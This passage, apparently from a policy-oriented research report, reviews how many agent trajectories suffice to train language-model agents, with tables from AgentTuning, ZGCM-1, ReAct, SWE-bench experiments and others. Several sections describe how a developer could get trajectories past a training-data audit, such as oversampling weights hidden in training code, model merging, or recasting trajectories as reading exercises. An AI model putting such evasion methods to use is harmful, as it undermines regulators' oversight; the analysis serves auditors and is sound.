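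To test whether the labels had to be right, Gan scrambled them among the decisions and retrained the student. For one of the three training runs, Gan gave each student positions from existing games and compared its next command with an expert's. The student trained on scrambled labels agreed with the expert 49.1% of the time, and the student trained on correct labels 48.4%. But when they played 116 tasks from start to finish, the student trained on scrambled labels completed 31.0% and the other 55.2%. This also bears on Han's use of loss, because two models can predict single steps about equally well and still differ greatly in how often they finish the task.

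### Format and competence

The first two rows of Gan's table come from the same trained models and differ only in how the models act. At 404 demonstrations, choosing actions from a list raised the success rate from 5.0% to 48.3%. The student had learned a good deal about what to do in the game but usually failed to express it in a form the software could use.

Format explains only part of the gap between the two students. With the list, the reasoning-trained student was still 24 points behind the action-only student at 404 demonstrations. At 98 demonstrations, the list raised its score only to 1.5%, while the action-only student reached 42.5%. With that little data, the reasoning-trained student had learned neither the format nor which commands to choose. Gan points out that when the reasoning is long, the command is only a small fraction of the text the student learns from.

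The number of passes over the data may also matter. Gan made only three, or about 350 updates at 200 demonstrations. Micheli and Fleuret made 100 passes over their 42 demonstrations, and their much smaller model completed 40% of the tasks while writing its commands freely. Gan's reasoning-trained student might also have learned the format from 98 demonstrations with more passes, but there is no such run.

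These results seem to conflict with SERA, where deleting the written reasoning from the trajectories made a 32-billion-parameter model much worse. In ALFWorld, a 1.7-billion-parameter student did better without the reasoning. The larger model could probably write useful reasoning and needed it for a harder task.

Format failures matter for a tools-only rule because a developer can fix them without any trajectories. An ordinary program made Gan's student choose from a list, and an audit of training data would not reveal that program. Experiments that let a small model write freely may therefore overestimate how many trajectories a developer needs. The fix is more limited at a computer's command line, where an agent can type almost anything, than in ALFWorld, which supplies a complete list of allowed commands at every step. Software can force command-line input into a valid form but cannot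 reduce the choice to a short list.

A model can also learn a format too narrowly. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 test environments without changing the tasks or the action descriptions. They tried one set of names with similar meanings and one of meaningless symbols. The table shows how four models did on ALFWorld before and after fine-tuning on trajectories, with results for the two sets of new names averaged.

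| Model | Before training, original names | Before training, new names | After training, original names | After training, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 7.5 | 6.0 | 30.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.0 |

Renaming barely affected the untrained models but removed nearly all of the gain from training. Three of the four trained models did worse with the new names than they had before training. In one case, Gu and colleagues renamed "go to" to "navigate to", and the trained agent kept typing "go to" even after repeated messages that the command was invalid.

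Results differed on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where Qwen3-8B rose from 10.8 to 86.4 after training and still averaged 82.6 with the new names. AgentLM-14B, an older model that other researchers had trained on different trajectories, fell from 61.2 to under 5 on another version of the same shop. Qwen3-8B seems to have learned how to shop from its trajectories, while AgentLM-14B seems to have learned little more than a fixed set of commands.

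This weakness does not prevent a developer who controls the environment from building a narrow agent, because the developer can keep the names used in training. It matters more for the general agents that a tools-only rule is meant to stop, which have to work with tools they have never seen. A few hundred demonstrations taught a very small model to do housework in one text game, using a list of allowed commands. Gan did not test that model with renamed commands or in any other environment.

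## Training mixtures in which agent data is a small share

Most of the experiments so far fine-tuned a model only on trajectories. Developers of general assistants usually mix some trajectories into large collections of conversation, mathematics and code, because the model has to chat as well as act. A developer hoping to get trajectories past an audit would use the same kind of mixture, so the auditor needs to know whether trajectories still teach agentic skill when most of the training data is something else.

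### AgentTuning's one example in five

In 2023 open models were very poor agents. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, for example, completed 2% of the household tasks in ALFWorld. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this without making the model worse at ordinary tasks. They had GPT-4, with some help from a cheaper model, attempt six kinds of tasks, including ALFWorld, online shopping, database queries and operating-system commands. Discarding the poor attempts left 1,866 trajectories, averaging about five turns each.

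They mixed these with ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The mixture follows a simple formula:

J(θ) = η · E_agent[log π_θ(y | x)] + (1 − η) · E_general[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with internal numbers θ assigns to the response y, given the instruction and history x. The first term averages its logarithm over the trajectories, the second over the conversations, and η sets the weight of the first. Training should raise J. (The paper calls J a loss to minimise, which would need a minus sign in front.)

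The group tried values of η from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the 7-billion-parameter model. It chose 0.2, which did best on six kinds of agent task absent from the training data, such as science experiments in a text game and simple chores in a web browser. So about one training example in five was a trajectory.

That is much larger than the trajectories' share of the examples on disk, which would be about 3%, since the pool of conversations has 60,766 entries. If training drew on the whole pool, each trajectory appeared about eight times as often as the average conversation. The weight η is in the training code, so an auditor who receives only the data cannot see it.

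### What the conversations contributed

Training on the mixture raised the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on tasks the mixture covered, from 2% to 84% on ALFWorld and from 4.4 to 63.6 on the shopping benchmark. The model's average over four general tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation barely changed. On the same tests, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 7% lower and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 1% higher.

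Zeng and colleagues also trained models on each kind of data alone. In the table, each score is an average scaled so that the mean across all tested models is 1. GPT-4 scores 2.75 on the tasks used in training and 2.13 on the new ones.

| Model size | Training data | Trained agent tasks | New agent tasks | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Both | 1.96 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 7 billion | Conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
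| 7 billion | Trajectories only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 13 billion | Both | 2.11 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 13 billion | Conversations only | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 13 billion | Trajectories only | 1.57 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 70 billion | Both | 2.55 | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| 70 billion | Conversations only | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 70 billion | Trajectories only | 2.47 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Training on trajectories alone made the two smaller models much worse at everything except the tasks in the trajectories. Even on those tasks, they did better when four fifths of their training was ordinary conversation. The mixture did not reduce agentic skill, and it improved the smaller models' skill.

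Scores on new tasks matter most for a rule about general agents, and on those tasks the trajectories did little for the smaller models. Training on conversations alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.38 to 0.64, and adding trajectories raised it to 0.67. The 13-billion model did slightly better without them. The trajectories clearly helped only the 70-billion model on new tasks, raising its score from 0.98 to 1.40.

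This also weakens the evidence for η = 0.2. The group picked that value on the 7-billion-parameter model, where the best mixture scored 0.03 higher than training without trajectories. Another table in the paper lists 0.65 instead of 0.67 for what looks like the same model, so noise could account for much of that gain. The scores on the new tasks are also a little too high because the group used them to choose η.

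Zeng and colleagues also examined why attempts failed. The original Llama 2 models mostly made elementary mistakes, such as invalid actions and endless repetition, and the trained models made far fewer. The researchers suggest that the trajectories activated an ability the models already had. The result for the 70-billion-parameter model fits this explanation better than the other results do.

### Agent-FLAN kept the ratio fixed

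*Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) followed a few months later and used a larger agent corpus of 24,703 samples, most of them from ToolBench, a collection of calls to online services. It mixed this corpus one to one with ShareGPT and did not test other ratios, so it does not show how the share of agent data affects skill. It did test different amounts of agent data. On HotpotQA, the first quarter of the corpus gave Llama-2-7B most of its gain, and each further quarter added less. The paper concludes that a small portion of agent data elicits most of the ability, though a quarter of this corpus is about 6,000 samples.

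The composition of the agent data also mattered. The group split each trajectory into skills such as reasoning about the next step, choosing a tool and filling in its arguments. Giving the easier skills less weight cut the training tokens from 37.3 million to 18.1 million, and the score on T-Eval, a test of tool use, rose from 64.9 to 66.3.

Developers also use ordinary data to control a side effect of training on agent data. A model that has seen tools only in examples where it should use them tends to call a tool when the user just wants an answer, or to call one that does not exist. Chen and colleagues added examples in which the user asks for a missing tool, and others in which tools are available but the user only wants to talk. These examples raised the score on a test of such errors from 84.5 to 89.1 and left the T-Eval score almost unchanged.

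Their results for FireAct show that training on search trajectories alone can harm other agent skills. The 7-billion-parameter FireAct model beat the original Llama 2 on HotpotQA (26.2 against 22.6), which has the kind of question it was trained on. But it scored 9.3 on T-Eval against the original's 27.4, and 40.4 against 78.7 on a test of avoiding needless tool calls. Agent-FLAN's mixture, by contrast, changed the 7-billion model's scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding by less than half a point each.

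### ZGCM-1 and its 3.54%

The ZGCM Team (2026), in *ZGCM-1*, trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model from scratch and published it with its data recipe. The fine-tuning set is far larger, at 4,921,933 examples, and has a far smaller share of agent data, at 3.54%, or about 174,000 examples. The rest are general data.

The agent data has three branches:

- **Web research.** The team collected 20,217 trajectories in which an agent searches the web and reads pages. Each appears twice in training, once with the agent's written reasoning and once without it.
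- **Software engineering.** This branch has 60,014 trajectories. In 30,014 of them the agent could run the code it was working on. In the other 30,000 it could only read and edit, and the team chose those by scoring 277,298 candidates on the quality of their evidence and tool use.
- **Terminal work.** Agents carried out tasks on a computer's command line. The team describes a set of 22,309 such trajectories, but built it for a later experiment and did not use it in the main run.

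The 3.54% is a share of examples, not tokens. The software branch is 1.2% of the examples, but its trajectories run from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens each. The whole fine-tuning set comes to 19.46 billion tokens. If that figure is for one pass through the data, the software branch alone is between 2.5% and 20% of the tokens, so an auditor would find it more easily by sampling tokens than by sampling examples.

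The team compared a sequential schedule, which trained the model on general data and then on agent data, with a joint schedule, which interleaved the two throughout. The joint schedule produced the better agent, and the team used it for the released model. *ZGCM-1* also reports that fine-tuning on agent data alone "leads to degraded interaction fidelity", because an agent depends on general instruction-following and reasoning.

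Both claims are consistent with the AgentTuning table, but they come without scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. The sequential schedule also ends with pure agent data, which can make a model forget earlier training, so its poor results may reflect the order of the data more than the share of agent data. The two schedules used the same kinds of data, so the comparison doesn't show whether 3.54% was better or worse than 1% or 10%.

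### Good at research, poor at repair

The released model answered 19.4% of the questions correctly on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, and 63.1% on WebWalkerQA, which requires moving through websites. Kimi-K2, a far larger model, scored 14.1% and 63.0%, but the comparison is rough because its scores come from other developers' reports and search results change over time. On a test the team built, in which an agent must find a described function inside a compiled program, the released model got 31 of 50 right and Qwen3-8B got 6.

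The model did badly at software repair, even though its training set had three times as many software trajectories as research ones. The best run in its family resolved 2 of 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified and completed 2 of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. By comparison, SWE-Gym's 7-billion-parameter model reached 10.6% on the full SWE-bench Verified after training on 491 trajectories and no other data.

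Dilution may explain this result, but there are other possible explanations. SWE-Gym started from a model specialised in code, whereas the ZGCM Team built its model mainly for mathematics and search. The test scaffold gave the agent a single command-line tool and at most 1,024 tokens per turn, while the software trajectories came from a scaffold that also had a file editor. *ZGCM-1* reports that agents do substantially worse when the tool format in use differs from the one in training. The test also had only 50 issues, and a model that fixes 10% of issues on average would fix two or fewer of them about one time in nine.

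The fine-tuning share also leaves out the data the model was trained on earlier, a problem that Kimi-Dev's mid-training raised too. Mid-training used about 600 billion tokens in all, and agent data made up 1.5% of the first stage and 3.3% of the last. If the middle stage's share was between those figures, the model had been trained on 12 to 17 billion tokens of agent data before fine-tuning began. The team credits mid-training for the model's ability to handle very long tasks and describes fine-tuning as bringing it out.

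### What other open recipes disclose

Developers of open models often publish the make-up of their training data, but seldom in a form that is easy to compare. The table gives the figures for five recipes from 2026, with a dash where there is no comparable number. Each developer describes only the mixture it settled on, so the table cannot show whether a different share of agent data would have worked better.

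| Recipe | Stage | Total | Agent or tool-use share | Share counts | Agent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZGCM-1* | Fine-tuning | 4.9 million examples | 3.54% | Examples | 19.4% on BrowseComp; 2 of 50 on SWE-bench Verified |
| *ZGCM-1* | Mid-training | 600 billion tokens | 1.5% to 3.3% | Tokens | Same model |
| *TrajLong* | Mid-training | 40 billion tokens | 25% | Tokens | – |
| *Laguna M.1/XS.2* | Fine-tuning | – | About 78% | Tokens | – |
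| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, mathematics only | Fine-tuning | 3.7 million examples | 49% | Examples | – |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, software only | Fine-tuning | 514,000 examples | 24% | Examples | 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified |

Agent data's share of the training mixture ranges from under 4% to more than three quarters, partly because developers have different goals. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes models for software work. Agentic coding makes up about 75% of their fine-tuning tokens, and agentic mathematics another 3%. The remaining 22% is ordinary data, which the developers included to keep the models from forgetting everything else.

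The 49% for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model from NVIDIA, covers 1.8 million worked mathematics problems that use a tool and 1.9 million that don't. As with C-World's single tool calls, a tools-only rule would presumably permit much of this data, so the 49% overstates the forbidden share. NVIDIA also turned existing mathematics and coding problems into tasks for a command-line agent, so an example's subject doesn't show whether it is a trajectory.

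Some reports describe their agent data without giving its share of the training mixture. NVIDIA trained its smaller *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on software trajectories built from SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym tasks, terminal trajectories, and conversations in which language models played the user, the agent and the tools. The Allen Institute for AI included multi-step function calls in the training data for *Olmo 3* (2025), along with cases where the model should decline because it lacks the right tool, which are similar to Agent-FLAN's extra examples.

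In three other recipes, the share of agent data is harder to define. The first, *Apodex 1.1* (2026), trains separate versions of a model on general, agentic and coding data, then merges their weights into one model. Agent data might be nearly all of one version's training set and absent from another's. Someone who saw only the general version's data would find no agent data, although the merged model can act as an agent. The method also suggests that a developer can combine general and agentic skill without mixing the data, which *ZGCM-1* found to be the better way.

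*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained partly on complete trajectories and partly on fragments. Its developers used a preliminary model to find the decisions where failed attempts tended to go wrong, then generated similar situations with a corrected action or continuation. Such a fragment can teach a specific agentic habit without recording a whole attempt.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, rewrite trajectories as reading exercises. In each exercise, the model reads long material from an agent's work and must find a passage, combine evidence from several places, or state what a file contained after a series of edits. They mid-trained Qwen3-14B on 10 billion tokens of these exercises and 30 billion tokens of ordinary text, then gave it standard fine-tuning that included agent data.

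Every version trained on one of the three exercise types beat a model with fine-tuning alone on all 12 agent benchmarks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exercises, because the baseline also went without the 30 billion tokens of ordinary text. In a fairer test with the same token budget, a version trained on all three types also beat models trained on the raw trajectories. An auditor searching for sequences of tool calls might find the first type of exercise, which keeps the full trajectory, but miss the other two.

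### The missing dilution experiment

None of this shows how far a developer can dilute trajectories with ordinary examples before they stop working. A simple experiment would be to fine-tune copies of one model on the same set of, say, 500 trajectories, mixed with 0, 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 ordinary examples, and test each copy as an agent. There seems to be no published study that does this, though one could easily be in the appendix of a technical report.

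*AgentTuning* comes nearest to isolating the effect of the agent data's share, because it used the same 1,866 trajectories at every ratio. But it varied how often the model saw them, not how much other data there was, and its smallest nonzero share was 10%. In the *Nemotron-Cascade 2* test, adding single-turn coding examples to software trajectories did not lower the resolve rate. If that test used the final dataset's proportions, trajectories fell from all of the examples to about a quarter. But a quarter is still a large share, and the added data also taught coding.

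The small shares in the table don't fill the gap, because they still amount to many examples. ZGCM-1's fine-tuning set contains 174,000 agent examples, about 35 times the number of SWE-smith's trajectories. A model that can learn from a small share of an enormous dataset would not necessarily learn from 500 trajectories in the same dataset.

Either result is plausible. If the number of passes stays the same, the model trains on each trajectory just as often however much ordinary data is added, and the AgentTuning results suggest that the ordinary data helps. But each ordinary example also changes the model a little, usually toward answering at once in prose. With hundreds of such changes between one trajectory and the next, a weak tendency to call tools might never grow stronger. The effect would probably be worst for FireAct's Llama models, which could not learn the search format even when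 trained on 200 trajectories alone, while a model like GLM-4.5 that could already act as an agent might be barely affected.

Even if dilution did harm, a developer could work around it. The training code can draw trajectories more often than their share of the files would imply, as AgentTuning's did. It can also save them for the end of training, which *ZGCM-1* found inferior but not useless, or train on them separately and merge the models. To rule out these workarounds, an inspector would need the training code and the order of the data as well as the dataset.

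## Agents built without any agent trajectories

A developer can build an agent without training on any trajectories, because ordinary software can run almost any language model in a loop. The results vary widely. Qwen 3-32B resolved 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified before the SERA group trained it, while the untuned coding models in the SWE-Gym experiments resolved 7% or less.

### How the loop works

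The program that runs the loop can be very short. Each turn has four steps:

1. The program sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling them, and the task.
2. The model continues the text, usually with some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a search for a person's name.
3. The program looks for a call in the agreed format and runs it.
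4. The program adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model.

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on turns. In symbols, the model draws its next piece of reasoning r and its next action a from a probability distribution:

r_{t+1}, a_{t+1} ~ P(· | c, h_t)

Here c is the fixed part of the prompt, P is the model, which doesn't change, and h_t is the record of all reasoning, actions and results up to turn t. By the last turn, h_t is a complete agent trajectory, so a developer who starts with no trajectories can produce as many as the model can complete.

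### ReAct's worked examples

The standard form of this loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it. PaLM had only been pretrained, at a time when the web contained hardly any logs of language-model agents, so it is about as close as published experiments come to a model trained on no agent trajectories.

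Instead of training the model, Yao and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, a method known as few-shot prompting. People wrote these examples by hand, alternating thoughts, actions and results. The thoughts were new, and to include them, they extended the set of actions A that the environment accepts to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. A thought has no effect on the environment, but it stays in the prompt and influences later steps.

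The table compares ReAct with a version without the thoughts and with systems other researchers trained for each task. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Examples in the prompt | Actions only | ReAct | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several searches) | 6 | 25.7 | 27.4 | 67.5 |
| Fever (checking factual claims) | 3 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 89.5 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 2 per kind of task | 45 | 71 | 37 |
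| WebShop (online shopping) | 1 | 30.1 | 40.0 | 29.1 |

The ALFWorld result attracted the most attention, because the trained system had learned from about 100,000 expert trajectories for each kind of task. But 71% was the score of the best of six prompts, as measured on the test games, and the average was 57%. The trained system was also a weak baseline, since Micheli and Fleuret's small GPT-2 model had already reached 95% with 3,553 demonstrations.

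On HotpotQA, searching did not improve on the 28.7% that PaLM scored when it answered from memory. Yao and colleagues read a sample of ReAct's failures there and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful.

ReAct prompting also needed a very large model. With the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, it was the worst of the four prompting methods on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned these smaller models on 3,000 successful trajectories generated by ReAct prompting. After fine-tuning, ReAct became the best of the four methods, and the 8-billion model outperformed the 62-billion model prompted with any of them. The weaker models did better when trained on trajectories than when shown worked examples in a prompt, and a stronger model could generate those trajectories.

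*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's success. It attributes the scores on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the test task, and finds that even replacing words in the examples with synonyms can make the agent perform worse. If this is right, an agent prompted this way is narrow, and someone has to find suitable examples for each new kind of task.

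### AutoGPT and GPT-4's time horizon

AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, dropped the worked examples. The user typed a goal, and the program asked GPT-4 to divide it into steps, choose commands for searching the web or editing files, and criticise its own progress. It became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within weeks, though users soon found that it often got stuck in loops and seldom finished long tasks.

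Later measurements fit that experience. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* that the original GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes. This means that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task in an agent scaffold and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

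P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·log t)))

where t is the time a person needs, and a and b are fitted for each model. The probability is one half when log t = a/b, and that value of t is the horizon.

GPT-4's horizon has an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, about a factor of two in either direction, but the gap between GPT-4 and later models is far larger than that. METR gives 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, although a correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

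Developers trained these later models for agentic work but also improved them in many other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of trajectories alone. OpenAI has never published what it trained GPT-4 on, and the data may have included some tool use, so we can't be sure GPT-4 was trained without trajectories.

### Demonstrations that stay in the prompt

Developers can now automate the search for suitable examples. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday errands across nine simulated apps, such as email, payments and music. The agent writes code that calls the apps' 457 functions. A task counts as complete only if the agent made the required changes and no others.

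The group first had GPT-4o attempt 147 training tasks and used a program to check the results. Each success went into a library of demonstrations that GPT-4o could use as examples for the tasks still unsolved. After several rounds, the library held solutions to 141 tasks, none of them written by humans.

For each new task, software then chose one or two trajectories from the library and placed them in the prompt. One method ranked the stored tasks by how similar their descriptions were to the new one. The top two matches may cover the same part of the new task. For example, if the task is to find a bill in an email and pay it, both may be about email. To avoid this, another method chose the pair that together covered as much of the new task as possible. The table shows results on 168 test tasks.

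| Demonstrations in the prompt | Tasks completed | Completed across repeated runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 21.9 |
| One written by hand, the same for every task | 50.6% | 40.5% | 14.6 |
| One from the library, chosen at random | 58.9% | 43.5% | 14.8 |
| One from the library, most similar task | 64.0% | 57.1% | 13.4 |
| Two from the library, chosen as a pair | 65.8% | 61.3% | 11.5 |

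Adding a single demonstration, regardless of which one, produced most of the gain, and choosing a relevant one produced most of the rest. Choosing a pair of demonstrations jointly beat ranking two separately (64.9%) by one or two tasks, which could be chance, though its lead in completing all three variants of a task was larger.

Gupta and colleagues also compared their agent with versions of Qwen2.5-32B that other researchers had trained for AppWorld. The best supervised method had reached 58.3% and the best reinforcement learning method 71.3%, and the prompted agent scored between them. On a harder set of tasks with unfamiliar apps, the prompted agent scored 38.7% and the best trained model 45.7%. The prompted agent uses GPT-4o, which is probably a stronger model than Qwen2.5-32B, so the comparison shows that prompting can compete with training in practice, but not that it gives a model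 as much skill.

These demonstrations are agent trajectories, but none of them are in the training data. The developer keeps them in a library on a server, and the model reads them only while it works. Each extra trajectory adds about 100,000 tokens of reading per task. The group also tried a version that shows the model short passages from the library, matched to its latest reasoning, and uses less computing. These passages generally helped, but added nothing once the prompt held the best pair of full trajectories.

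### Testing a pretrained model as an agent

Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4o, and METR tested GPT-4, after both models had been through fine-tuning of an undisclosed kind. Testing a model straight after pretraining would be a better way to check what it can do without agent training, but a model at that stage tends to continue a prompt rather than follow its instructions. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, consider it infeasible to test such models on real agent tasks from start to finish. ReAct's results with PaLM are a partial counterexample, but its tasks were short and came with worked examples. Kimi-Dev's four models also ran in SWE-Agent without fine-tuning, and the one with the most training did not do best.

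Qin and colleagues turn successful trajectories into nearly 6,000 multiple-choice and completion questions. For example, the model reads an issue and the first steps of an agent's attempt to fix it, then picks the best next step from several options. They report that scores on these questions track how well models do as agents once their developers finish training them, while scores on ordinary benchmarks do not. Six models with nearly equal scores on a general knowledge test differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after training was finished.

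This kind of test worked less well for NVIDIA. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* used other measures of a pretrained model's potential, such as how well it predicts the next tokens of real agent runs. These measures improved with mid-training but did not reliably predict the final results. NVIDIA instead fine-tuned every candidate on the same agentic data, at least 33 billion tokens of it, and compared the resulting agents. An inspector could do the same on a smaller scale, but this would not show where a skill came from. A model that becomes a good agent after 100 trajectories might have had hidden agent training, or it might have practised answering single questions about code.

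### Agent transcripts in pretraining data

Many agent transcripts are now public. *AgentLogs* (2026) gathers 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agents from 40,565 popular projects. GitHub displays these logs on public project pages, so developers did not have to opt in. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found another 14,789 sessions that a logging tool had saved as text files inside 1,441 projects, and *SWE-chat* (2026) has almost 18,000 from developers who agreed to publish theirs. The smallest of these collections is almost three times the size of the SWE-smith training set.

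None of this proves that any particular pretraining corpus contains transcripts. The text files are the most likely to get in, since a developer who copies whole projects for their code may copy the logs too. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, most pretraining corpora, including NVIDIA's, contain almost no agent interactions. A model may also learn less from stray transcripts than from curated ones. Pretraining normally makes a model predict every token, including the tools' outputs, and NVIDIA found that training on those outputs in mid-training produced worse agents.

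Deliberate use is much better documented, and Qin and colleagues already described a growing trend in 2025. Several projects have used agent data in mid-training or found new ways to make such data:

- *Let It Flow* (2025) used about 300 billion tokens of trajectories that stronger models had produced in simulated environments.
- *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) found that a base model with this extra stage beat the original after the same fine-tuning, whichever fine-tuning set the researchers used.
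- *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) starts from finished code and invents a record of an agent writing it.
- *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) finds multi-step procedures in ordinary web text and converts them into tool-use trajectories.

The last two make the boundary hard to draw, because no agent ever attempted the tasks in the form the records show.

NVIDIA's mid-training mixture includes over a million trajectories, totaling about 39 billion tokens. In one experiment, the company mid-trained one model on 100 billion tokens of the full mixture and another on the same amount without trajectories. After identical fine-tuning, the first resolved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified and the second 60.5%, while a model with no mid-training resolved 59.7%. The trajectories added about three points, or roughly 15 issues, for models that received much more agent data after mid-training.

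### Why an agent-free starting model is hard to certify

The word "base" in a model's name used to imply that the model had only been pretrained, but Yandex used it for a model whose final training stage included tool use. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) describes general pretraining on 17.5 trillion tokens, followed by a stage of reasoning and agent data. The agent data included 7 billion tokens of work in simulated databases and about 1 billion tokens of web search, which together equal about 0.05% of the general pretraining data.

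The team applied the same fine-tuning to the model from before and after this last stage. The version without the stage resolved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the version with it resolved 54.2%. Most of the difference may come from the mathematics and programming in the same stage. But an earlier version trained on reasoning without tool use did substantially worse than a comparable Qwen base model on most agent benchmarks, and adding tool use closed much of the gap.

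Yandex published these details. A developer who downloads a model from a company that discloses less would have to trust the company's account, since the training data does not come with the weights. Even an honest company can be sure only about the trajectories it added on purpose. It could search its corpus for the formats that common logging tools use, but would probably miss transcripts that people had pasted into blog posts or forum threads. Certifying that a model was trained without agent trajectories would require checking every stage from the start of pretraining, and deciding whether a rewritten web page counts as a trajectory.

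## Why the sufficient amount differs between experiments

In published experiments, the sufficient amount ranges from zero to many thousands of trajectories. The table lists the main experiments that scored an agent on whole tasks after adding a known number of trajectories, roughly in order of how much agent training the starting model already had. Token totals marked "up to" are the number of trajectories multiplied by the maximum length allowed for a training example. A count can include several solutions to one task, as in *R2E-Gym* (2025), where 3,321 trajectories cover 2,048 tasks.

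| Experiment | Starting model | Earlier agent training | Trajectories added | Tokens | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMI | GLM-4.5 | Yes | 78 | 3.3 million | AgencyBench | 45.1 | 73.5 |
| *daVinci-Agency* | GLM-4.6 | Yes | 239 | 20 million | SWE-bench Verified | 60.8 | 63.2 |
| *ZGCM-1* | Own 7.4-billion model | Yes | 174,000 | – | BrowseComp | – | 19.4 |
| Kimi-Dev | Final 72-billion model | Simulated | 100 | Up to 6.4 million | SWE-bench Verified | – | About 38 |
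| Kimi-Dev | Final 72-billion model | Simulated | 5,016 | Up to 321 million | SWE-bench Verified | – | 48.6 |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 0 (two in the prompt) | 0 | AppWorld | 35.1 | 65.8 |
| SERA | Qwen 3-32B | Some tool use | 400 | Up to 13 million | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4 | 33.5 |
| SERA | Qwen 3-32B | Some tool use | 16,000 | Up to 524 million | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4 | 46.6 |
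| LIMI | Qwen3-8B | Some tool use | 78 | 3.3 million | AgencyBench | 7.3 | 10.6 |
| Gan | Qwen3-1.7B | Some tool use | 98 | – | ALFWorld, choosing from a list | – | 42.5 |
| SWE-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None known | 491 | 9 million | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0 | 20.6 |
| SWE-Playground | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None known | 704 | 28 million | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0 | 31.2 |
| *R2E-Gym* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None known | 3,321 | 46 million | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0 | 34.4 |
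| SWE-smith | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None known | 5,016 | – | SWE-bench Verified | 6.8 | 40.2 |
| Skywork-SWE | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None known | 8,209 | – | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-Dev | Qwen2.5-72B, pretrained only | None known | 5,016 | Up to 321 million | SWE-bench Verified | – | About 38 |
| C-World | Qwen2.5-7B | None known | 1,170 (first round only) | – | MCP-Universe | 4.4 | 15.3 |
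| FireAct | Llama-2-7B | None known | 500 | – | HotpotQA | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| AgentTuning | Llama-2-7B | None known | 1,866 | – | ALFWorld | 2 | 84 |
| ReAct | PaLM-540B | None known | 0 (two in the prompt) | 0 | ALFWorld | – | 57 |
| LM-BUTLER | GPT-2, 345 million | None | 42 | – | ALFWorld | – | 40 |
| LM-BUTLER | GPT-2, 345 million | None | 3,553 | – | ALFWorld | – | 95 |

### What the starting model already knew

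Kimi-Dev is the cleanest test of the effect of earlier training. The final model needed at most 100 trajectories to reach a resolve rate that took the pretrained-only model about 5,000. The two models had the same size, trajectories and test, so only their earlier training can explain the gap.

Model size seems to matter less. Qwen3-8B still failed at nearly everything on AgencyBench after training on LIMI's 78 trajectories. But when Shen and colleagues trained the same model on SERA's data, it resolved 31.7% of SWE-bench Verified, more than the 32-billion-parameter version without that training. Although the two benchmarks differ, the result suggests that the smaller model mainly lacked examples, rather than the capacity to learn the skill.

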